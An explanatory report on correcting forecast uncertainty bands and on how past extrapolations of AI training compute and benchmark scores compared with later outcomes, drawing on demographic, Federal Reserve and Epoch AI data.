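The long window was better for men and the short one for women. Men's life expectancy had risen by only 0.1 years per year since 1950, partly because deaths from heart disease rose. Around 1980, men's gains sped up again, while women's slowed. For a forecast made in 1950, no window within the century's data would have helped much. Extrapolating the gains since 1900 would have put men's life expectancy in 1980 at 81.2 years, more than eight years too high.

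Lundström and Qvist preferred the last 50 years of mortality data to the whole century, and suggested that 25 might be better for short- and medium-term forecasts. They preferred recent data mainly because the causes of the decline had changed. Before 1950, mortality fell because fewer people died of infectious diseases, whereas the later decline came mostly from fewer deaths from chronic diseases such as heart disease. Knowing why mortality fell can justify dropping old data when a statistical test can't. But they compared how well the model fitted different periods and didn't test which window forecast best. They also wanted the record to be roughly as long as the forecast, which was a reason not to use only 25 years, since the forecast ran to 2050.

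The choice of window can have a large effect on AI forecasts. TasteVal's compute multiplier, measured against general capability instead of time, doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn used the later rate instead of a judgement-based figure of about 8 in the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might speed itself up. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe the result as a naive extrapolation. It uses a rate measured over about nine months to forecast more than two years ahead, but by Lundström and Qvist's rule of thumb, that much data would support a forecast of only about nine months.

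## How should a band be corrected when past errors do not fit it?

Widening the band is often the wrong correction when past errors are larger than it implies. The table describes four invented sets of twelve standardized errors. Each set has a root mean square of 1.5, so the errors are typically 50% larger than the band's model predicted.

| Pattern | The twelve errors | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
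| Nearly all on one side | Average +1.2, standard deviation 0.9 | Growth rate too low | Move the central forecast |
| Too large on both sides | Average near 0, standard deviation 1.5 | Volatility too low | Widen the band at every horizon |
| Growing too fast with the horizon | Root mean square 1.0 at one year and 1.9 at three years | Shocks carry over, or the pace changes | Widen the band more at long horizons |
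| One large miss | Eleven errors with a root mean square of 1.0, and one error of 4.0 | A rare event or bad data | Find the cause before widening |

In the one-sided case, making an 80% band 50% wider would bring its coverage to about 79%, but nearly every miss would lie above it. Moving the forecast up by 1.2 standard deviations would give about 85% coverage without widening the band. The shift only helps if the bias continues. US forecasts of short-term interest rates a little over three years ahead averaged 1.8 percentage points too high between 1996 and 2015, and Reifschneider and Tulip think chance is an unlikely explanation. They still treat future forecasts as unbiased, because forecasters should learn from their mistakes. A fixed extrapolation rule doesn't adjust to its errors, so its bias will last as long as the cause does.

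A forecaster can compare standardized errors at different horizons to find out whether errors grow faster than the band predicts. If the volatility estimate is too low, the errors are too large by the same ratio at every horizon. If shocks carry over into the next year, the ratio rises for a few years and then levels off, and a carry-over parameter like the one Farmer and Lafond matched to their hindcasts can correct the band. If growth rates change, the ratio keeps rising.

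A single error of four standard deviations should occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of twelve if errors are normally distributed. Widening the band by half would make it too wide for the other eleven forecasts, and a 95% band widened that much would still miss the outlier. The cause may be in the data. Reifschneider and Tulip adjust US growth figures for later changes in the definition of GDP, such as the inclusion of software investment, because forecasters could not have anticipated them. A forecaster of AI benchmark scores would need a similar adjustment if somebody corrected the test questions. If the data do not explain the error, the forecaster has to decide how often to expect another like it. The Fed's twenty-year record of errors includes the 2007–2009 financial crisis, so a forecaster who uses it assumes one such crisis every twenty years.

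### Scaling the band

If errors are too large on both sides, the simplest remedy is to multiply the band's width on the log scale by

√(observed error-size ratio / expected error-size ratio)

where the error-size ratio is the average squared standardized error. These twelve invented errors are independent:

−2.6, −1.9, −1.5, −1.1, −0.6, −0.4, +0.4, +0.7, +1.2, +1.7, +1.8, +2.1

Their squares add up to 27, so the observed ratio is 2.25. If the expected ratio is 1, the band should be 1.5 times as wide. But in hindcasts that estimate volatility from seven past changes, the expected ratio is 1.5, so the band should be only 1.2 times as wide.

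Twelve errors give only a rough estimate of the widening factor. A chi-squared variable with 12 degrees of freedom lies between 4.4 and 23.3 in 95% of cases, so if the errors are normal and unbiased, the 95% interval for the widening factor runs from √(27/23.3) to √(27/4.4), or about 1.1 to 2.5. In the illustrative series, the 80% band extends by a factor of 6 either way at three years. Widening the band by half raises that 6 to about 15, and using the ends of the interval raises it to about 7 or 85.

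Multiplying by 1.5 is not quite enough, because the factor is an estimate. With that multiplier, a 95% band based on the normal distribution extends 2.9 of the original standard deviations either way, while one based on Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom extends 3.3.

A forecaster who had good reason to trust the original band might widen it less. Suppose the forecaster thought, before seeing the errors, that the width had a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of 1.35. Weighting that belief and the twelve errors by their precision gives a correction factor of about 1.3. The smaller correction is reasonable if the belief has a basis, such as a longer record for a similar series, but it can also be an excuse for leaving a bad band alone.

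### Replacing the band with past errors

Scaling keeps the shape of the model's distribution, which may be wrong. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) examined 1,001 time series from a forecasting competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the stated share for the data used to fit the models, but much higher for their forecasts.

Williams and Goodman proposed an alternative in 1971. As Gardner (1988) describes it, the forecaster makes hindcasts from successive starting points, refitting the model each time, and then uses the percentiles of the resulting errors in place of the model's band. Gardner knew of no applications since 1971 and blamed the procedure's tedium, but a modern computer can do the work in seconds.

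Having few past errors is still a problem. In the invented set, the 80% band runs from the 10th percentile, about −2.4, which lies between the two lowest errors, to the 90th, about +2.0, which lies between the two highest. A 95% band is impossible because even the full range of errors has only an 11 in 13 chance, or 85%, of containing the next one. Reaching 95% would take 39 errors, and separate bands for each horizon would need that many at every horizon. Standardizing the errors allows pooling across horizons, but the band then depends again on the model's assumption about how errors grow.

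### Mapping simulated paths onto past errors

A band gives a range for each year separately, but a pension model, for example, needs complete paths of future birth rates. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors* (2024), correct such paths with a method called quantile mapping. They started with 5,000 simulated paths for Finland's fertility rate up to 2070, from a model in which women stop postponing births by 2050. The correction has four steps:

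1. Make hindcasts with the same model and record the logarithm of each observed value divided by its forecast.
2. Fit a distribution to these errors. Let its width grow with the horizon, but don't let it shrink.
3. For each future year, rank the simulated paths from lowest to highest.
4. Replace each path's value with the value at the same rank in the distribution of past errors around the central forecast.

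A path that ranks 4,500th of 5,000 in 2040 moves to the 90th percentile of the error-based distribution for that year. Each path therefore keeps its rank, but the spread matches past errors.

Duerst and colleagues kept the bias in the errors because they expected it to continue. Their model had tended to overestimate fertility, so the correction lowered the median for 2070 from 1.56 to 1.44 children per woman. It also changed the 95% band for that year from 1.20–2.03 to about 1.1–1.7. The corrected band is wider in the first years but narrower by 2070, so multiplying the whole original band by one factor could not have produced it.

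In the validation data, covering up to 47 years of forecasts, the corrected 95% band contained 91% of the observed values, compared with 73% before correction. Its average width also fell, from 0.77 to 0.66 children. The corrected 80% band contained 75% of the observed values, up from 47%.

This test is not fully independent, because 46 of the 47 validation years for Finland and Sweden were also used for the correction. Only Denmark was left out of the correction entirely. Beyond 15 years, all the errors used for the correction come from four hindcasts, which start in 1974 and 1975 in Finland and Sweden. If fertility behaved unusually in those countries over those decades, the method would treat the resulting errors as a lasting bias of the model.

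### What conformal methods guarantee

In machine learning, conformal prediction refers to methods that build a band from out-of-sample errors. The simplest version ignores the signs of the errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. For an 80% band from n errors, it uses the error in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the band's half-width. With the twelve invented errors, this is the eleventh, so the band extends 2.1 standard deviations either way.

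The guarantee assumes that the next error is equally likely to take any of the 13 places when ranked with the 12 past errors. The chance that it is no larger than the eleventh-smallest past error is then 11/13, or about 85%. The errors need not be normally distributed, and the forecasting model need not be right. The guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones, though a finite 95% band needs at least 19 past errors.

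However, the 85% coverage is an average over all the sets of twelve errors the forecaster might have had. About one set in ten would produce a band with true coverage below 71%. The guarantee fails if the trend changes, because the next error is then more likely to be the largest so far. Overlapping forecasts can also invalidate it.

Adaptive conformal intervals avoid the assumption about rankings by adjusting the band after every outcome. The forecaster starts with a target miss rate of 0.2 and updates it:

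new target = old target + g × (0.2 − miss)

Here miss is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and g controls the speed of adjustment. If g is 0.1, a miss lowers the next target by 0.08, which widens the band, while a hit raises it by 0.02. Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

actual miss rate − 0.2 = (first target − final target) / (g × T)

The target can never fall below −0.08, because at zero or less the band is infinitely wide and cannot miss. The actual miss rate therefore cannot exceed 20% by more than 2.8/T. This bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if the trend changes pace several times.

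With ten forecasts, though, the limit on the miss rate is 48%, and it takes 56 forecasts to bring it down to 25%. Some of the hits may also come from bands too wide to be useful. With only the twelve invented errors to draw on, two misses at the start would make the third band infinitely wide. For three-year forecasts, each correction also arrives three years late.

The basic guarantee holds in small samples, but not when the trend changes. The adaptive guarantee still holds when the trend changes, but it requires more forecasts than any annual AI series can provide. Neither guarantees coverage for the next forecast after a change.

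### Adding a change of pace

If the past errors include no change in growth rate, none of these corrections can show how much to widen the band for one. A forecaster can instead combine two scenarios. For the illustrative series, suppose there is an 80% chance that growth continues at 4.5-fold a year and a 20% chance that it rises to 9-fold immediately after the forecast origin. The forecaster simulates 8,000 paths from the first scenario and 2,000 from the second, then uses the 10th and 90th percentiles of all 10,000 as the band.

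| 80% band for growth over three years | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Original band | 15-fold | 540-fold |
| Original band widened by half | 6-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 20% chance of faster growth | 18-fold | 1,200-fold |

The last two bands have similar upper ends, but the widened one also allows for much slower growth, which the scenario gives no reason to expect. The mixture also raises the median from 90-fold to about 125-fold.

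The result depends heavily on the scenario's probability. At 10%, the upper end is about 840-fold, and at 30% it is about 1,600-fold. A short record can hardly narrow down that probability, since twelve years without a break are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly probability as high as 22%. Alders and De Beer, writing in Lutz and Goldstein, argue that forecasters cannot derive the chance of a structural change directly from historical data and must use their judgement. If the past errors already include a change of pace, widening the band to fit them and then adding the scenario would count the same risk twice.

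### Past errors as a benchmark

The Federal Reserve sets its forecast bands directly from past errors. As Reifschneider and Tulip described in 2017, it averages the root mean square errors of up to six forecasting groups at each horizon. About 70% of outcomes should fall within that average error of the central forecast. Three years ahead, the typical error for unemployment is about 2 percentage points, so a forecast of 5% has a band of 3% to 7%.

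Using several groups adds little information, because their errors had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. At long horizons, the forecasts explained little or none of the variation in the economy. Errors for growth two or three years ahead were around 2 percentage points, while growth had a standard deviation of 1.8. When forecasts explain this little, the forecaster should consider replacing the central forecast with a simple average before correcting its band.

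The main objection to using past errors is that they describe past conditions. US forecast errors shrank in the mid-1980s and grew again after the financial crisis. The Fed uses past errors as a benchmark and asks each policymaker whether uncertainty is now higher, lower or about the same. In well over half of the summaries published since late 2007, most policymakers judged it higher than normal. The Fed did not adjust the published figures to reflect those answers, so readers could see both the historical record and the policymakers' reasons for departing from it.

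Demographers have more often adjusted the band itself, usually by narrowing it. De Beer and Alders first used time-series models, which gave a 95% band of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman for Dutch fertility in 2050. They then analysed first, second and later births separately and narrowed the band to between 1.1 and 2.3, a little over half the original width. In *Norway's Uncertain Demographic Future*, Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2001) made a milder adjustment, restricting their simulated fertility rates to between 0.5 and 4.0.

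The narrower Dutch band is hard to reconcile with past errors. It extends 0.6 children either way for a forecast about fifty years ahead, but roughly one in ten official European forecasts had missed by that much after only ten years. Alders and De Beer point out that a forecaster who considers another fall in fertility like that of 1965–1975 very unlikely can leave out the forecasts that failed to anticipate it. They note that including every past forecast isn't neutral either, because recent forecasts outnumber old ones, while the errors at long horizons come only from old ones.

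Anyone who leaves a past surprise out of a band needs to argue that nothing similar will happen. Finnish fertility was fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s, then fell to a record low of 1.26 children per woman in 2023. Duerst and colleagues say demographic theories did not predict the decline. Narrowing a band should also require stronger evidence than widening it, because people tend to be overconfident. Reifschneider and Tulip cite psychological studies in which people regularly underestimated their uncertainty, often by large margins, even when they were experts or had been thoroughly warned about the bias.

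## How well have extrapolations of training compute held up?

Researchers have published growth rates for training compute since 2018, so some of their extrapolations are now old enough to check. The first extrapolation was too high by a factor of almost 4,000 after five years. A later one has been right to within about a third, though partly because of lucky timing.

### How researchers estimate the compute of one model

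The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Developers often don't publish the total, so researchers reconstruct it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, shows two ways of doing this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. One is to count the operations needed to process an image and multiply by the number of images processed during training, which gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other starts from the hardware and assumes that the chips reached a third of their peak speed:

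2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI found that the two methods often agree about this closely, but for a 2016 project that searched for better network designs, they differ by 40%. Some inputs are little more than guesses. OpenAI could only work out that the production version of Google's 2016 translation system needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the research version, so it used the geometric mean, about 32. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two or three. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two.

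Training compute is harder to estimate for closed commercial models. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which gave a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and it estimated the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores.

### The 2018 extrapolation

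OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. OpenAI didn't predict how long this growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. The test below therefore covers the growth rate, not OpenAI's judgement.

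1. AlphaGo Zero's compute was 300,000 × 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 15 March 2023, 64.9 months later. That is time for 19.1 doublings, or 550,000-fold growth.
3. The forecast for March 2023 is therefore about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 3,700.

GPT-4's training compute was 12 doublings below the forecast, which put it 40 months behind schedule. No plausible error in the estimates could explain a miss of this size. The forecast is also sensitive to how the doubling time is rounded. OpenAI first gave it as 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts, and using that figure would lower the forecast by a third.

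The extrapolation was already about 270 times too high when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. alexlyzhov (2021) calculated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, had used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero two years before.

Much of the error comes from one data point, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch's current table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's figures imply. Epoch doesn't explain the figure in the table, but it noted in a 2024 analysis that most of the compute for AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master went into simulating games to generate training data. The current figure may leave out that compute. Without AlphaGo Zero, the record in October 2017 would have been Google's translation system, and the doubling time since AlexNet would have been 4.4 months. Extrapolating at that rate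 gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for March 2023, which is too high by a factor of nine. But a forecaster in 2018 had no obvious reason to exclude the largest and most famous training run.

### Would an error band have contained GPT-4?

OpenAI's own figures are enough to calculate a band using only data from before the forecast origin. They contain six successive records, given here in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

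| Record | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Growth since last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 | |
| Visualizing CNNs | November 2013 | 0.0062 | 1.1-fold |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 | 16-fold |
| DeepSpeech2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 3-fold |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 | 260-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,620 | 21-fold |

The random-walk formula for uneven dates gives a volatility of 2.5 on the natural-log scale, so a typical yearly shock changes the level by a factor of 12. With only five changes from which to estimate the volatility, the 80% band for March 2023 extends by a factor of about 330,000 above and below the forecast. The band runs from 2 × 10²³ to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and easily contains GPT-4's training compute.

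By this standard, a miss by a factor of 3,700 was not unusual. However, the band would have been little help in planning for 2023, since its lower end is less than twice AlphaGo Zero's compute and its upper end is physically absurd. A straight line with independent noise accounts for 90% of the variance in the six records and gives a narrower band. The lower end of its 80% band is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4 falls within the 95% band but not the 80% band.

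### Two trends from 2022, one of them too slow

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and split the recent ones into two groups. Training compute for regular-scale models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. For a small group of unusually large models that first appeared in late 2015, it had doubled every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. They warned that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

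A forecaster of the largest future run would naturally have extrapolated the large-scale trend, which stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. That trend gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4, which is too low by a factor of ten. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too low by a factor of about 36. Even with the doubling time at the fast end of the interval, 7.7 months, the Grok 4 forecast is 16 times too low. The interval is a range for the growth rate, so nobody should have expected it to cover the outcome.

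The growth rate for regular-scale models held up better. Its doubling time of 5.7 months is equivalent to 4.3-fold growth a year, and Epoch found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024. This match only weakly confirms the extrapolation, because the 90% interval for the later rate runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

### Four to five-fold a year

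In 2024, Epoch recommended 4 to 5-fold a year as the baseline growth rate for the training compute of notable models and frontier models. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3 and got 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. Epoch's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the data behind the growth rate included both models, so the check partly tested how well the trend fit data it was based on.

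Epoch therefore repeated the exercise with growth rates from before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Those rates give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The range contains the outcome, but after less than three years its upper end is about nine times its lower end, because the forecaster wouldn't have known which rate to use.

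The first proper test came after publication. The table extrapolates from Gemini Ultra, the largest known run when Epoch made its recommendation.

| Model | Release | Forecast at 4-fold | Forecast at 5-fold | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Training compute grew 4.3-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Epoch earlier estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would raise the growth rate to Grok 3 to 5-fold a year.

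These scores overstate the forecast's accuracy because both target dates are days when a company set a new record. The day before Grok 3 came out, Gemini Ultra still held the record, and the same forecast was five to seven times too high. Both records also came from one company, xAI. Without it, the largest known run in July 2025 would have been OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth since Gemini Ultra would have been only 2.5-fold a year.

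A volatility band helps readers judge how much skill these forecasts show. In Epoch's current table, the compute used in the largest training run to date grew by an average of 5.3-fold a year between the end of 2012 and the end of 2023, with a volatility of 1.5. Yearly changes ranged from no growth in 2017 to 115-fold growth in 2014. A random walk with this volatility gives an 80% band for Grok 4 that extends by a factor of 16 either way. The forecast's error of about 30% is much smaller than that band would lead one to expect, so either the forecast was lucky or the band is too wide.

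There is some evidence that the band is too wide. The correlation between one year's change and the next is −0.46, so a slow year tends to follow a big jump. With eleven changes the standard error is about 0.3, so this doesn't rule out a random walk. But it is hard to reconcile with the +0.45 implied by the carry-over correction that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, which would have widened the band. If the negative correlation is real, many shocks partly reverse, and the 80% factor for a five-year forecast falls from about 250 to about 20.

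### Which compute counts?

Two analysts can extrapolate "training compute" correctly and disagree by orders of magnitude because they mean different things by it.

Training compute for the average notable model and for the largest run can grow at different rates for years. Before GPT-3, these rates were 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, and forecasts that extrapolate them differ by a factor of almost 50 after five years. Extrapolating the trend in a subfield can also mislead. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but Epoch attributes much of this to catching up with larger models in other fields. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year after they reached the frontier around 2020.

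In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own attempts, and it is unclear whether the compute used to produce those attempts counts as training compute. Producing them can take far more compute than learning from them, which may be why the two estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 200. Including the two AlphaGo programs lowers Epoch's growth rate for frontier models since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. What counts as training compute is also unclear for today's reasoning models, which learn partly from their own attempts at problems.

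Estimates of training compute usually leave out other compute. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, not the earlier runs developers used to choose the settings. Inference, the compute used to run a finished model, is also excluded, although OpenAI noted in 2018 that it already accounted for most neural-network computing. A developer can therefore get better results by letting a model work longer on each answer, and that progress won't appear in a training-compute series.

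A newer model may also use less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The highest training compute to date doesn't fall when this happens, but extrapolating from one flagship model to the next would have wrongly predicted an increase for GPT-5.

### What cannot be scored since mid-2025

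If training compute grew 4 to 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A search found no compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so this projection can't be checked. Epoch AI's table ends in September 2025, and in July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Growth of 10,000-fold takes 5.7 years at that rate, so the trend probably includes few if any runs from 2026 and isn't evidence that growth continued that year.

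The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch puts the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at a third of that speed, the site could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. It is unknown whether anyone has used it that way. The public record would look the same if growth had stalled or if developers had stopped releasing enough information to estimate training compute.

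### Arguments for a slowdown

Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing as fast as the 2018 trend would soon become unaffordable. He was right about that rate. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. At the same price per operation, the run that the 2018 trend implied for March 2023 would have cost more than $1 trillion, about the figure OpenAI had given for the world's yearly hardware budget.

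However, similar arguments were a poor guide to what came next. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the 3.4-month trend was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that chip shortages, engineering difficulties, limited budgets and undisclosed models might explain the slower growth of large models. Yet the compute used in the largest training run rose eightfold in the eleven months between Google's PaLM in April 2022 and GPT-4. The limits were real, but budgets could grow far more than the trend at the time suggested.

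Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch now estimates 3.5-fold. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $15 billion in four years. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value because these trends follow from hardware economics. Hardware economics also limits how long the growth can last.

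One limit on the growth of training compute is how long training runs can last. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would grow between 3- and 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could use more chips instead, either in larger clusters or spread across several sites. According to Epoch AI, more chips already account for 40% to 48% of growth, depending on whether one counts the ten largest models or the five largest.

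The supply of chips is a harder limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Even after allowing for longer runs, the largest run's share of that supply must rise by about 40% a year to sustain 5-fold growth. At that rate, a share of 10% would reach 100% in a little over six years. Epoch AI notes that the top developers still use only part of the world's AI compute, so they can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share. After that, their growth would depend on chip production, which would be difficult to speed up because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

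If growth in the largest run fell to 2.5-fold a year, the volatility band would barely help detect it. With a volatility of 1.5 and eleven past changes, the expected path would take more than 40 years to leave the 80% random-walk band around a forecast of 5-fold annual growth. Chip sales and the length of training runs would show the slowdown much sooner.

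## How well have extrapolations of benchmark scores held up?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a system's score is usually the percentage it solves. One-year forecasts of single benchmarks have missed by less than a point to 20 points, and the forecasts with larger errors were mostly too low. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has been much easier to extrapolate. The highest ECI score rises by about 15 points a year, and a forecast made in December 2025 was off by only about one point after nine months.

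### Why percentages need a different scale

Training compute can keep doubling, but a percentage cannot pass 100. Scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the pace. The logit transformation turns this curve into a straight line:

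ln(score / (L − score)) = k(t − t₀)

With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 50% has a logit of 0, 88% has a logit of 2, and 98% has a logit of about 4. A forecaster can extrapolate the logit as they would the logarithm of compute, then convert the result back to a score, which keeps the band between 0 and 100%. A band of one logit either way runs from 27% to 73% around a forecast of 50%, but only from 87% to 98% around a forecast of 95%. An error of five points is therefore more serious near either end of the scale than in the middle.

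The limits may not be exactly 0 and 100%. As Ho and colleagues point out, random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in a test can keep even a perfect system below 100%. The assumed ceiling matters most when scores are close to it. If a system scores 80% and the forecaster expects a gain of two logits, the forecast is 97% with a ceiling of 100%, but only 84% if flawed questions lower the ceiling to 85%.

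### An early fit hardly constrains the later path

While scores are low, the logistic formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Halving the ceiling L and moving the midpoint t₀ earlier by ln(2)/k gives nearly the same early curve, so early data can show how fast the score is growing but not where it will level off.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on the spread of technologies such as solar power, measured how far forecasts miss when the ceiling is unknown. He simulated 10,000 S-curves with 50 yearly observations each and fitted them on the logit scale. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the estimated midpoint was three years too early. The forecasts stayed close to the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then flattened too soon. This bias lasted until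 the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve, although the estimated growth rate was about right throughout.

Fitting the raw values instead of the logits gave a median estimate closer to the truth, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the ceiling. Wagenvoort also tested a correction that simulates new curves with the fitted growth rate and noise, measures how far their estimated ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. At 5% of the curve, the corrected median was close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the ceiling. However, the correction requires the right noise model and fairly good estimates of growth and noise, and a benchmark with a handful of record scores has too little data for that.

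Benchmark forecasters can avoid most of this bias by fixing the ceiling at 100%, since scores can't go higher. They still have to estimate the pace and midpoint from a few scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their own method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models are still on the flat part of the curve. Forecasts based on such estimates would predict progress that is too slow.

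### Hindcasts of benchmark scores

David Owen's early study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues made hindcasts with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four roughly equal groups and used each method to forecast each later group from all the groups before it. Two of their six methods use an S-curve to predict benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. The other four extrapolate a general measure of ability along a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where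 users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The ranking of the methods is not very reliable. Elo ratings gave the second-best result when combined with release dates and the worst when combined with compute, perhaps because there were so few frontier models. Picking the best of six methods also makes that method's error look smaller than it would be on new data. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors of 8 to 10 points probably understate how far off a year-ahead forecast would be.

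In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used openly available models from one period to fit an S-curve for each of six benchmarks. Each curve should lie above 98% of the models trained with a given amount of compute. They tested this coverage by counting how many models from the next period, about three months long, fell below the curve.

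The 98th percentile was chosen over the record because a single model with a suspicious score can set the record. For example, one small model scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. A score like that can distort a frontier series, which tracks record scores.

Coverage stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks. But at 96% coverage, twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended coverage by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the S-curve. The data also contain fewer independent tests than models, because many models are variants of the same base model. In the last period, 197 models are based on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

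The clearest failure was on competition mathematics, where too many newer models scored above the curve. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Training methods can quickly make the relationship between compute and scores obsolete for one skill while it holds for another. The coverage test also used only compute levels found in both periods, so it can't show whether the curves extend to larger training runs.

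### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, a date that has now passed. They extrapolated Elo ratings by release date because the other inputs are often unavailable for commercial models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting solution gets 0 and matching human experts gets 1.

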